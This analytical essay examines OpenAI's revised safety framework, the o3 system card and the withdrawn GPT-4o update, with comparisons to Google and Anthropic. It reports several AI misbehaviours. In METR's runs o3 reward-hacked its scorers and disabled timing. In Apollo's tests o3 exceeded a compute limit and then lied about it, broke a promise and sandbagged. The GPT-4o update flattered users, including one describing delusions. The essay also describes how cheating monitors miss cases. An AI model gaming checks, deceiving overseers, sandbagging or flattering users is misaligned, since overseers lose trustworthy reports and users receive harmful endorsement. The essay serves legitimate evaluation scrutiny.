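OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside checks. In 2023, it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations by reproducing the findings or reviewing the methods. Such audits would have been particularly useful for automated tests, because auditors could rerun them and see whether a better prompt changed the scores. In Version 2, OpenAI promises independent testing only when it thinks a release warrants it. Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had also ignored the audit promise and called the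 new text "weaker but more honest".

The two critics disagreed about another deletion. Version 1 had included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", risks that no one had yet identified. Stein-Perlman welcomed the deletion because he thought the process had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. Mowshowitz wanted to keep it because, he argued, revising the framework once a risk becomes known doesn't replace looking for it beforehand. His argument is stronger where automated tests come first, because someone has to look for the dangers that no fixed test covers. Under version 2, OpenAI also tracks a risk only if it can build or adopt tests that measure it, which could leave out dangers that people recognise but don't yet know how to test for.

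### GPT-4.1 and the limits of coverage

That same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but it doesn't define "frontier". It covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. When OpenAI derives a new model from one it has already found to be below the High capability threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures.

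OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, but it may have run the tests and kept the results private. It could also have argued that GPT-4.1 was weaker in the dangerous areas than models it had already assessed, so it would have learned little from full testing. But a developer can't reliably spot an unexpected increase in capability without testing for one. A quick automated run is the obvious way to check, and OpenAI had given frequent releases like this one as its reason for building scalable evaluations. If those tests were as practical as it suggested, running them and publishing a page of scores would have taken little effort.

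Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful new models. Her criticism fits GPT-4.1 well, because the definition determined whether the public would see any results, however fast the tests were.

### The case for OpenAI's design

Most of the experts quoted in Fortune discussed other changes, especially OpenAI's decision to stop tracking the risk that its models could manipulate people, and a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* did connect the scalable evaluations with the reports of shorter testing, writing that, according to Johannes Heidecke, automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance".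 In the company's earlier reply, Heidecke's remark was about speed and thoroughness, and automation was a separate point. The framework gives no figure for how much time automation saves.

OpenAI's design still has advantages. Running automated tests on every covered model and expert checks on a few makes sensible use of scarce experts. Repeating the same tests also makes it easier to see how quickly dangerous abilities are growing. If OpenAI fixes its thresholds before it sees the results, it will find an unwelcome score harder to explain away, although outsiders can't check whether it does so while the thresholds stay secret. Stein-Perlman thought version 2 was clearer than version 1 about how tests and safeguards fit together, and he praised its broad scope, which includes some powerful AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally.

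The procedure can work well when a score is alarming. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the past few days. Staff spent more than three weeks gathering further evidence and running more evaluations, and on 1 September the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

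High scores already attract attention, but the framework is weakest when scores are low, because the process can then end without anyone looking further. OpenAI could address this by sending a random sample of low-scoring models to experts for a full deep dive. Some of those checks would find nothing, but over the years they would help the company estimate how often its automated tests miss something.

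## What the o3 system card and outside testers showed

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025, five days after the Financial Times report. Its Safety Advisory Group had found that neither model reached the High level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The system card, published the same day, sets out the evidence for this finding. It was also the first public evidence of what OpenAI's faster testing could produce.

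### Who and what produced the results

Software ran and scored most of the tests in the card. These are the main results for o3:

| Who or what produced the result | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Standard harmful requests | 98–100% safe answers, depending on the category |
| Software | Harder harmful requests | 92% safe answers |
| Software | Known jailbreaks | 97% and 100% safe answers on two sets |
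| Software | Hacking puzzles, 12 attempts each | Solved 89% at high-school level, 68% at college level, 59% at professional level |
| Software | Attacks on two simulated networks | Solved neither without partial solution code |
| Software | Hands-on laboratory knowledge | Above the 80th percentile of PhD experts (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Software | Reproducing code changes by OpenAI staff | 44% |
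| Human red-teamers | About 1,000 hours of probing for biological risks | 309 unsafe conversations, of which OpenAI's new filter would have missed four |
| Human red-teamers | Comparing answers about images | Generally safer than o1 |
| METR | Long software and research tasks | Completed tasks that take people about 90 minutes half the time; some cheating |
| Apollo Research | Scheming and sabotage | Less scheming than o1, but still some deception |
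| Pattern Labs | Hacking challenges | Solved 16 of 19 easy, 7 of 13 medium and 0 of 4 hard ones |
| US and UK government institutes | Cyber and biological risks, among others | No results in the card |

People did a lot of the work behind the automated tests. Specialists in biological threats helped write the questions, 19 PhD scientists took one of the tests to provide a human baseline, and a biosecurity expert checked the model that graded the long answers. OpenAI can reuse nearly all of this work for its next model, which is the best reason to believe that automation saves it time.

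But o3's new ability to browse the internet could invalidate older tests. It could look up the answers to published hacking puzzles, and OpenAI reported only the scores without browsing. o3 also passed nearly all of the tests that used fixed sets of harmful requests, so those tests could show little more about it. The o3 card has no result for adaptive automated attacks like those OpenAI had run on o1-preview.

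Some scores are hard to interpret without reading transcripts of the runs. On college-level hacking puzzles, o3 scored 68%, up from o1's 13%. OpenAI attributed the improvement over earlier models to better use of tools and long attempts, which suggests that o1's low score partly reflected trouble with the tools. On a test of replicating published AI research, o3 scored 18% and o1 scored 23%, and OpenAI didn't explain why the newer model did worse. OpenAI said o4-mini did poorly on one set of software management tasks because it hadn't followed the submission format, and that more elicitation might have helped.

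Biology was where o3 came closest to OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would make them High. All four of its biology tests were fixed sets of questions, and two were of little use for deciding whether o3 had reached the threshold. Even GPT-4o beat the average human score on the virology questions. OpenAI described the long-form questions about making a biological threat as close to saturation, meaning that better models had little room to score higher.

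On the remaining two sets, o3 scored below the expert consensus. However, it beat most individual experts on hands-on laboratory knowledge, and a browsing version that rarely refused beat the median expert at correcting faulty protocols. It isn't obvious that a model with these scores would be little help to a novice. The Safety Advisory Group may have had good reasons for its finding, but OpenAI didn't publish the indicative thresholds, so readers can't tell how far below them o3 fell.

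Mowshowitz wanted experts to test the model directly in borderline cases like this one. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours on biological risks, but OpenAI used the results to check its filter, not to measure how much the models could help someone cause harm. The filter caught 305 of the 309 conversations that the red-teamers flagged. OpenAI acknowledged that this test didn't cover attackers who change their approach after the filter blocks them.

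### Versions, hours and dates

OpenAI was clearer about which versions it tested than it had been with o1. It ran its scalable evaluations throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran a final automated sweep on the "launch candidates". For the most dangerous subjects, it also tested "helpful-only" versions, which it had trained not to refuse. The final sweep addresses much of the complaint about o1's checkpoints. It is also a good use of automation, because repeating the whole set by hand would be impractical. The hacking test alone had more than 100 puzzles, each run 16 times, which meant over 1,600 runs for every version of the model.

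The human results are less clear on this point because the red-teamers who compared answers about images saw several near-final checkpoints of each model, and OpenAI pooled the results.

The card gives no start or end date for any of the testing. It gives a duration only for METR's work, which took 15 days, and a number of hours only for the biological red-teaming. A thousand hours could mean 50 people working for half a week or five people working for five weeks. The five people would have had much more time to learn how the model behaved and return with better attacks.

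### METR's evaluation

METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI gave METR some of its own results and context for interpreting what METR saw, which should have helped with problems like those METR had with o1's tools.

METR mainly used two sets of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST consists of software tasks that METR had also timed people doing. RE-Bench consists of a few harder AI research problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* said RE-Bench has five tasks and the broader suite almost 200, and warned against reading much into a result from only five tasks.

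METR mainly measured each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This was about an hour and a half for o3 and about an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both models did better than any other public model METR had tested, and better than METR had projected from the earlier trend. That made it riskier to rely on methods developed for earlier models. Some of o3's behavior also made its scores harder to trust.

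In some runs, o3 cheated. In one task, it had to write fast code for a graphics chip, and scoring software compared the code's answer with a correct one. o3's code searched the program's memory for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated, and returned that. The code also disabled a step the software needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly. In another case, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always gave full marks.

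OpenAI reported in the card that METR had found such attempts in roughly 1% of all runs. Seven weeks after the release, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gave a fuller account of this kind of cheating, which is usually called reward hacking. METR counted 8 cases in 1,087 runs on HCAST (0.7%) and 39 in 128 runs on RE-Bench (30%). On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in all 21 runs. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function there, which made it easier to get around.

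METR's June figures total 47 cases in 1,215 runs, or nearly 4%. METR didn't explain why this is higher than the 1% in the card. The two counts may cover different runs, and the June count includes failed attempts. METR also had to judge what counted as cheating. On one task, o3 often looked for leaked answers that didn't exist, and METR decided to include this. Still, METR found many of the failed attempts only because its staff read every run of the three tasks on which they had already caught o3 cheating.

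### How METR found the cheating

The cheating fooled the scoring software, so METR had to find it in other ways. On RE-Bench, METR's staff looked at runs with suspiciously high scores. This wouldn't work on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail and a successful cheat gets the same score as an honest pass. There, METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the runs and report anything suspicious. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed every run that METR counted.

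METR also compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together, they found five real cases. Looking for high scores caught three and the monitor caught four, but only two were caught by both. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but each method missed cases that the other found, and METR concluded that its count for o3 might be a significant underestimate. It had spent little time improving the monitor's prompt and thought a much more accurate monitor might be feasible.

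Automation was useful here mostly for choosing what people should read. METR's staff could easily recognise the cheating when o3 described its plan. In other cases, they had to know the task well and read the code carefully, and a faster test run would not have saved them any of that work.

The cheating also made o3's abilities harder to measure. Undetected, it would have inflated o3's scores, which is at least an error on the side of caution. METR gave successful cheats a score of zero. This stops a model from getting credit for work it didn't do, but it could understate the model's abilities, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. To find out, testers would have to close the loophole and run the task again.

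METR's later experiments show how testers can investigate an unexpected result when they have time. METR reran the task on which o3 had always cheated, using each of several prompts 20 times, and checked whether o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. It did in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and also in 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked o3 to use only the methods the designer had probably intended, and 70% when it said the work would support research on Alzheimer's disease. With 20 runs per prompt, these differences could easily be chance, but asking politely clearly didn't solve the problem. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

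METR didn't have direct access to o3's private reasoning, so it arranged a pilot in which OpenAI ran a classifier written by METR on the reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI sent back the 15 that scored highest and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR's staff read them and confirmed that the reasoning in the flagged cases was about cheating.

### What METR was willing to conclude

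METR didn't think its results showed a significant catastrophic risk from o3, but it described its evaluation as preliminary. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* quotes METR as believing that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

METR saw no sign in o3's output of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, but OpenAI noted in its summary that sandbagging wouldn't necessarily be visible there. OpenAI also reported METR's wider point that outsiders can give only limited assurances about a model's safety by testing the finished model's abilities. Testing during development, testing for sandbagging and allowing for known gaps in elicitation could all make those assurances stronger.

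OpenAI didn't dispute any of this in the card. It also repeated its warning that test scores are only a lower bound on a model's abilities, which makes it harder to conclude that a model "on the cusp" of High was still below it.

### Apollo, Pattern Labs and the government institutes

Apollo Research tested whether o3 and o4-mini would deceive people in pursuit of a goal. Its tests strongly push a model to follow a given goal, so they measure what the model will do under pressure, not how often users will see that behavior. In one scenario, the model had 100 computing credits for an urgent job and instructions not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original budget. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool, then used it anyway. Both models schemed less than o1 in these tests, and Apollo thought it unlikely that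 either would cause catastrophic harm in this way.

Apollo also found that o3 would sometimes deliberately underperform on a test, even when its instructions gave it no goal. The scenario was artificial, but the result is evidence that the sandbagging METR worried about can happen. If a model can lower its own score on purpose, running the test faster or more often doesn't make the score more trustworthy.

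The clearest sign of incomplete outside testing is in Apollo's appendix to the card. Apollo measured how well the models could sabotage another model when told to do so. It planned up to five runs per test and reported the best one. Because of "operational constraints", some tests had fewer runs, some had only one, and some had no results for o3. Fewer runs tend to lower the best score, since a model with a 30% chance of succeeding in each run has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). Apollo rightly called its results a conservative lower bound. Even so, o3's average score was 0.58, against 0.05 for o3-mini.

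Lack of time would explain the missing runs, but so would technical faults or limits on how many queries Apollo could make. Neither Apollo nor OpenAI specified the constraints in the card. Automation should make it easier to do more runs, so if OpenAI's testing had become more efficient, Apollo hadn't fully benefited.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other assessors. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo would work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training checkpoints and monitoring systems. METR had asked for testing during development, and this arrangement is much closer to that than anything OpenAI described for o3.

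Pattern Labs, a security company, gave o3 challenges in avoiding detection, attacking networks and finding flaws in software. o3 did better than o3-mini but solved none of the four hardest challenges, and Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. This agrees with OpenAI's own finding that o3 couldn't complete an attack on either simulated network without being given part of the solution, and it supports OpenAI's automated cyber tests. The support is weaker than it could be because both sets of tests can underestimate a model that gets off track in a long task. Pattern Labs saw o3-generation models abandon a workable strategy after a minor setback, which a better scaffold might have prevented.

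The American institute tested the models' cyber and biological capabilities. The British one tested these too, along with chemical risks, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. The o3 card lists only the subjects they tested, whereas the institutes had published their findings on o1 in a joint report. Their biological results for the new models would have been especially useful, because OpenAI thought these models were close to the High threshold.

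### Fifteen days and "less than a week"

METR's 15 days and the Financial Times's earlier report that some testers got less than a week can both be true, because METR was one of several groups. Nobody has published how long Apollo, Pattern Labs, the institutes or the individual red-teamers had.

The versions of the model that testers received may also explain part of the difference. OpenAI says it gave outside assessors early checkpoints and, later, the final launch candidates. A tester could have spent two weeks on early versions and only a few days on the model that OpenAI planned to release, much as METR had with o1-preview.

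The length of METR's access isn't entirely clear. The Decoder described a three-week evaluation, which matches the card if OpenAI was counting working days. Either way, METR must have been testing for more than a week when the Financial Times published its report. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* made the broader claim that OpenAI was now giving its evaluators "just days", which is therefore wrong about at least one important tester.

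METR's access also hadn't been shrinking steadily. METR had 17 days between its first access to o1-preview and that model's release, and only a week with an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 before its release in February 2025. METR's access to o3 was fairly normal by OpenAI's recent standards, but METR's own caveats suggest that those standards weren't good enough.

### How OpenAI's claims held up

OpenAI's claim that software had made testing more efficient fits the card well. Its staff could hardly have run thousands of tasks on several versions of two models, then repeated them on the launch candidates, without a lot of automation. It is plausible that the same tests now took less time, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card how long they took or how long they would have taken in 2023. Some of the tests, such as the simulated networks, were new, so there was no earlier run to compare them with.

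The o3 release is evidence against the idea that automated tests can replace human probing. Outside testers found the most surprising result, o3's cheating, by reading individual runs and understanding the tasks well enough to see what had gone wrong. A company that had looked only at the scores would have concluded that o3 was unusually good at writing fast code. On the other hand, Apollo's fixed scenarios, often run at least 100 times each, revealed deception that might never have appeared in an ordinary conversation. Automated tests can evidently find strange behaviour when someone has anticipated it and built a test for it.

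We can't tell from the o3 release whether the shorter window was enough for a sound decision, because nobody evaluated the same checkpoints for much longer. In a fair comparison, one team would have stopped at 15 days while another kept working on o3 for two more months, improving the tools and prompts. If both had reached the same finding, OpenAI would have had good evidence that its shorter window was enough.

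METR's work after the release is the closest substitute. It revealed more about the cheating, but in June METR still considered the behaviour "relatively benign", which mildly supports the decision to release o3. The work didn't address biology, where OpenAI had placed its models just below High, so even a modest gain from better elicitation could have changed the result.

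## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025 after its tests had looked good

Eight days after releasing o3, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed even their bad ideas. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. According to the Taipei Times (2025), ChatGPT reportedly replied, "Seriously, good for you for standing up for yourself".

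OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then explained how its review had missed the problem. The review had combined automated evaluations, human testers and a trial with real users, and the testers' judgments had conflicted with the quantitative results. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared late on 29 April, as VentureBeat (2025) reported. It attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers. OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. In a blog note of the same title, the developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

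### How the update became sycophantic

In part of the training for an update, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

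For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

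OpenAI usually tests such changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. Separate tests can't reveal a fault that appears only when the changes are combined, so catching one depended heavily on the final review.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) showed in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* that the message told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. In its May account, OpenAI attributed the fault to training and mentioned the system prompt only as a quick fix. If the wording did matter, testers could have missed the fault just by giving the model different instructions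 from the ones in ChatGPT.

### What each part of the review found

OpenAI described four kinds of checks on an update like this one. The trial with users came after the safety checks, but OpenAI did not say what order the others came in or how long any of them took.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Automated tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
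| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers talking to the model and judging how it came across | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Not published, but the update presumably passed, since a failure blocks a launch |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

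OpenAI also tests for catastrophic risks, but only on models that may be at the frontier. It red-teams only those models and risky new kinds of product. It didn't say whether the update had either kind of testing. It had expected the change to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it.

None of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured sycophancy. A model can solve maths problems, write good code and refuse to help criminals while still praising users' worst ideas, so good scores on those tasks are no evidence about sycophancy. The safety evaluations were also a poor fit, because they mostly tested how the model responded to users with bad intentions, while the person at risk from sycophancy was usually the user.

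OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but it had not turned any of this work into a required pre-launch test. Automation is supposed to make it easy to add tests for known problems, so the effort involved is a poor excuse for the omission.

The trial with users was in some ways worse than no evidence, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used them as one of the measures of whether the training had worked. If flattery earned better ratings, it would raise both the model's reward in training and its score in the trial. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, so that answers look preferable without being better. The evaluators in the trial were ordinary users, who have such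 quirks.

Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a trial covers 100,000 conversations, and that the user describes a delusion in 10 of them. If flattery gets a thumbs-up in an extra 1% of conversations, that adds 1,000 approvals. Ten terrible replies can't outweigh those, and some of the ten users may have been pleased too. Somebody would have to find and read the ten conversations to notice the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if each had one conversation a week, the same rate would mean 50,000 such conversations every week.

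Users' later attachment to GPT-4o is another reason not to treat their approval as a sign of safety. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that users objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and that OpenAI restored it. Yet OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Many of the reasons people had for wanting to keep the model were surely harmless, but a preference test can't separate those from the others.

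### How OpenAI weighed the testers against the numbers

OpenAI wrote that its evaluations and user trial were positive, and that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the trial had liked the model. In May it called this decision "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the testers had been noticing something its other measures missed.

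Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, traced this to the launch process, in which concerns about a model's general behaviour couldn't block a launch in the way that safety tests for catastrophic risks could. The process therefore didn't require anyone to resolve the concerns that testers raised.

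OpenAI's decision to launch the update despite some testers' doubts is easy to judge too harshly. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI didn't disclose how many testers had doubts, whether any of them wanted to delay the launch, or how often its testers have such doubts. If they find something slightly off in nearly every update, their doubts are weak evidence of a problem in any particular one, and stopping each time would block nearly all updates.

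The testers' focus on tone may also have distracted people from the real danger. Cinoo Lee, a co-author of a later journal study on sycophantic AI advice, told reporters that her team had tested whether tone mattered by changing it while keeping the content of the answers the same. Fortune (2026) reported that tone did not affect the results. If that is also true of GPT-4o, making the update sound less gushing would not have been enough, because the harm came from what the model was agreeing with.

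But rather than immediately launching or shelving the update, OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers to spend a few more days working out what bothered them, for instance by giving the model bad plans and false beliefs to see whether it would push back. OpenAI mentioned no deadline, and few users would have noticed a delay, since the company didn't plan to announce the update. OpenAI's review of ordinary behaviour seems to have had no equivalent of the deep dives in its framework for catastrophic risks.

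The decision also bears on whether automated tests can replace human testers. OpenAI had kept its human testers but followed the measurements when the two conflicted, so the launch went ahead much as it would have without them. OpenAI concluded that it should be "critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing", which is close to saying that automated tests can't replace human testers, at least for model behaviour.

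### Release and withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. In a post on X that VentureBeat quoted, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic and annoying. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, 28 April, it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

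OpenAI's automated tests and its trial had both missed the fault, though it wasn't subtle and users found it within a weekend of ordinary use.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's May post contains a fairly long list of commitments:

- OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' judgement, and even if A/B tests looked good.
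- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the launch process.
- Spot checks and interactive testing would count for more in the final decision.
- OpenAI would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and build better tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
- In some cases, users who opted in could try a model in an "alpha" phase and give direct feedback before launch.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

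The first promise matters most. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop launches. Under the new rule, a tester's misgivings could be enough to stop a launch, and the company couldn't dismiss them just for being qualitative.

How much this changes in practice depends on details OpenAI left out, such as who can block a launch and how serious a concern has to be. A concern that a model seems "slightly off" might still not be enough to block one. OpenAI also didn't promise to tell the public when testers disagreed with the scores, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the rule had ever stopped a launch. The promise of new sycophancy tests is easier to keep and check, but those tests mainly protect against a repeat of this fault.

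### Whether a test for sycophancy would have caught it

Adler (2025), who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked on 8 May in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* why the company hadn't caught the problem. He wrote that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and definitely should have had some for sycophancy. But he thought the missing tests were only part of the problem, and he also asked what they would have shown and whether the withdrawal had really fixed ChatGPT.

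Adler ran his own sycophancy tests on ChatGPT and did not find a clean fix. He described the results as "extremely weird" and concluded, "We're a long way from making AI behave." Altman had blamed the last couple of updates, but OpenAI had withdrawn only the latest, so the version it restored may have had a milder form of the same fault.

Adler's first question is difficult to answer. A simple automated test would put the same question to the model twice, once from a user who favours an idea and once from a user who opposes it, and count how often the model agrees with the user. This would take little compute to run on every update. OpenAI would then have to decide how much agreement is too much, since a model that never agrees with anyone is also faulty. Comparing an update with the previous version would show whether the problem had grown worse, but not whether the previous version was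 acceptable.

Short tests can also miss what happens in long conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less effective in them, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, an article on Adler's later study of a user whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Adler suggested that companies use AI to search their users' conversations for concepts rather than keywords. Such automated monitoring after release could find problems that no one had written a test for.

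Many outsiders test models through OpenAI's interface for developers, which can lack the instructions and filters that ChatGPT has. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models this way in 2025, it warned that many of its findings wouldn't carry over to ChatGPT. Outsiders also can't go back and check the April update, because OpenAI's most recent fixed version of GPT-4o for developers dates from November 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI could answer Adler most directly by running its new sycophancy tests on the withdrawn model, if it kept a copy, and publishing the scores.

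### How far the case applies to o3, and whether more time would have helped

The GPT-4o case is limited evidence about o3. The update changed the personality of an existing product, and its fault was a tendency towards sycophancy, not a dangerous ability. OpenAI had purpose-built tests, thresholds and the Safety Advisory Group for biological and cyber risks, but none of these for sycophancy, so the failure doesn't show that its biological and cyber tests were bad.

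The cases do share a weakness of all fixed tests, which can miss problems they weren't designed to find, and a good overall result can make that easy to forget. OpenAI wrote that it had extensive testing for the frontier risks it was "aware of", while real-world use helped it spot subtler problems. Relying on users to find problems is tolerable for a fault in tone or style that OpenAI can undo in a day. It would be a terrible way to discover that a model can help someone make a virus more dangerous, because withdrawing the model wouldn't undo the help it had already given.

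A longer pre-release window would have done little by itself, because another month of the same offline evaluations would have produced the same good scores. A longer A/B test might have helped a little. OpenAI admitted in its first post that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and users might have tired of the flattery after a few weeks. But the test would have had to measure that change, and the metrics OpenAI described were aggregates of ratings, preferences and usage.

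Extra days would have been much more useful to the testers who felt that something was off, provided that OpenAI let them investigate and was willing to wait for the results. Extra days would also have been much more useful in the alpha phase. Users noticed the problem within a weekend of the update's release, so a few days of testing by a few thousand volunteers who could complain in their own words would probably have been enough to find it.

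## What Google, Anthropic and Meta said about automation and speed

OpenAI's competitors were also releasing new models every few months, but they didn't defend themselves in quite the same way. When critics attacked Google for reporting its safety tests late, its reply didn't mention automation. Anthropic published measurements of how much time automated testing could save, and admitted that it was testing under time pressure. Meta planned to automate most of its risk reviews, but these covered new features in its apps and were not tests of a frontier model.

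### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card (Google's name for a system card). Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement didn't include the word "safety". In April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had apparently broken promises it made to the US government and at international summits.

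The "experimental" label partly explains the delay. Gülen (2025) reports in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Waiting makes some sense for ordinary faults, since early users can help find them and the model may soon change. It makes much less sense for dangerous abilities, because if Gemini 2.5 Pro could have helped someone make a weapon, it could have done so while it was still labeled experimental.

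Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, the day OpenAI released o3. In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Other experts told Gülen that it lacked details they needed to assess the model's risks.

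Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities, including hacking, autonomy and deception, according to MIT's AI Agent Index, a public record of AI agents and their safety testing. For autonomy, Google used RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks on which METR had caught o3 cheating, and concluded that the model was below its threshold. Google also said that its own staff and outside raters red-teamed the Gemini app to find unknown problems, so people were still doing at least some of the open-ended searching.

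The dispute resumed in August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating international safety pledges. The letter, which the activist group PauseAI released and TIME first reported, said that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". One signatory, Baroness Kidron, said in a comment on PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) that it was important to understand the timeline and know who had tested the model.

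Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments. In Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025), a spokesperson said that the company's models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The statement gave no date for the institute's testing, so Kidron's question about the timeline went unanswered. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the findings came in time to affect the release.

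All of this is good evidence that Google reported late, but very weak evidence that it tested too briefly. A company can test a model for months and take weeks to write up the results, or test it for days and publish a card at launch. OpenAI's o3 card, for example, came out on time but gave no testing dates. A late report is still a problem, because outsiders can't object to weak evidence before the public gets the model. But automation might not have helped Google report sooner, since the delay may have come from writing, internal review or the company's policy on experimental models.

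Google was more punctual with the model card for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of these documents, dates the card's latest update to 18 November 2025, the day the model launched. That addresses the parliamentarians' main complaint, but readers would still need testing dates to know whether Google had allowed enough time for testing.

### What Anthropic's auditing tools sped up

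Anthropic went much further than Google in automating its tests and explaining how. In May 2025, it published its first detailed alignment assessment in the system card for Claude Opus 4, investigating whether the model deceives people or pursues goals its developers didn't intend. While testing that model, Anthropic's researchers built AI agents to do parts of the investigation. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reported that these agents let the researchers run many audits in parallel.

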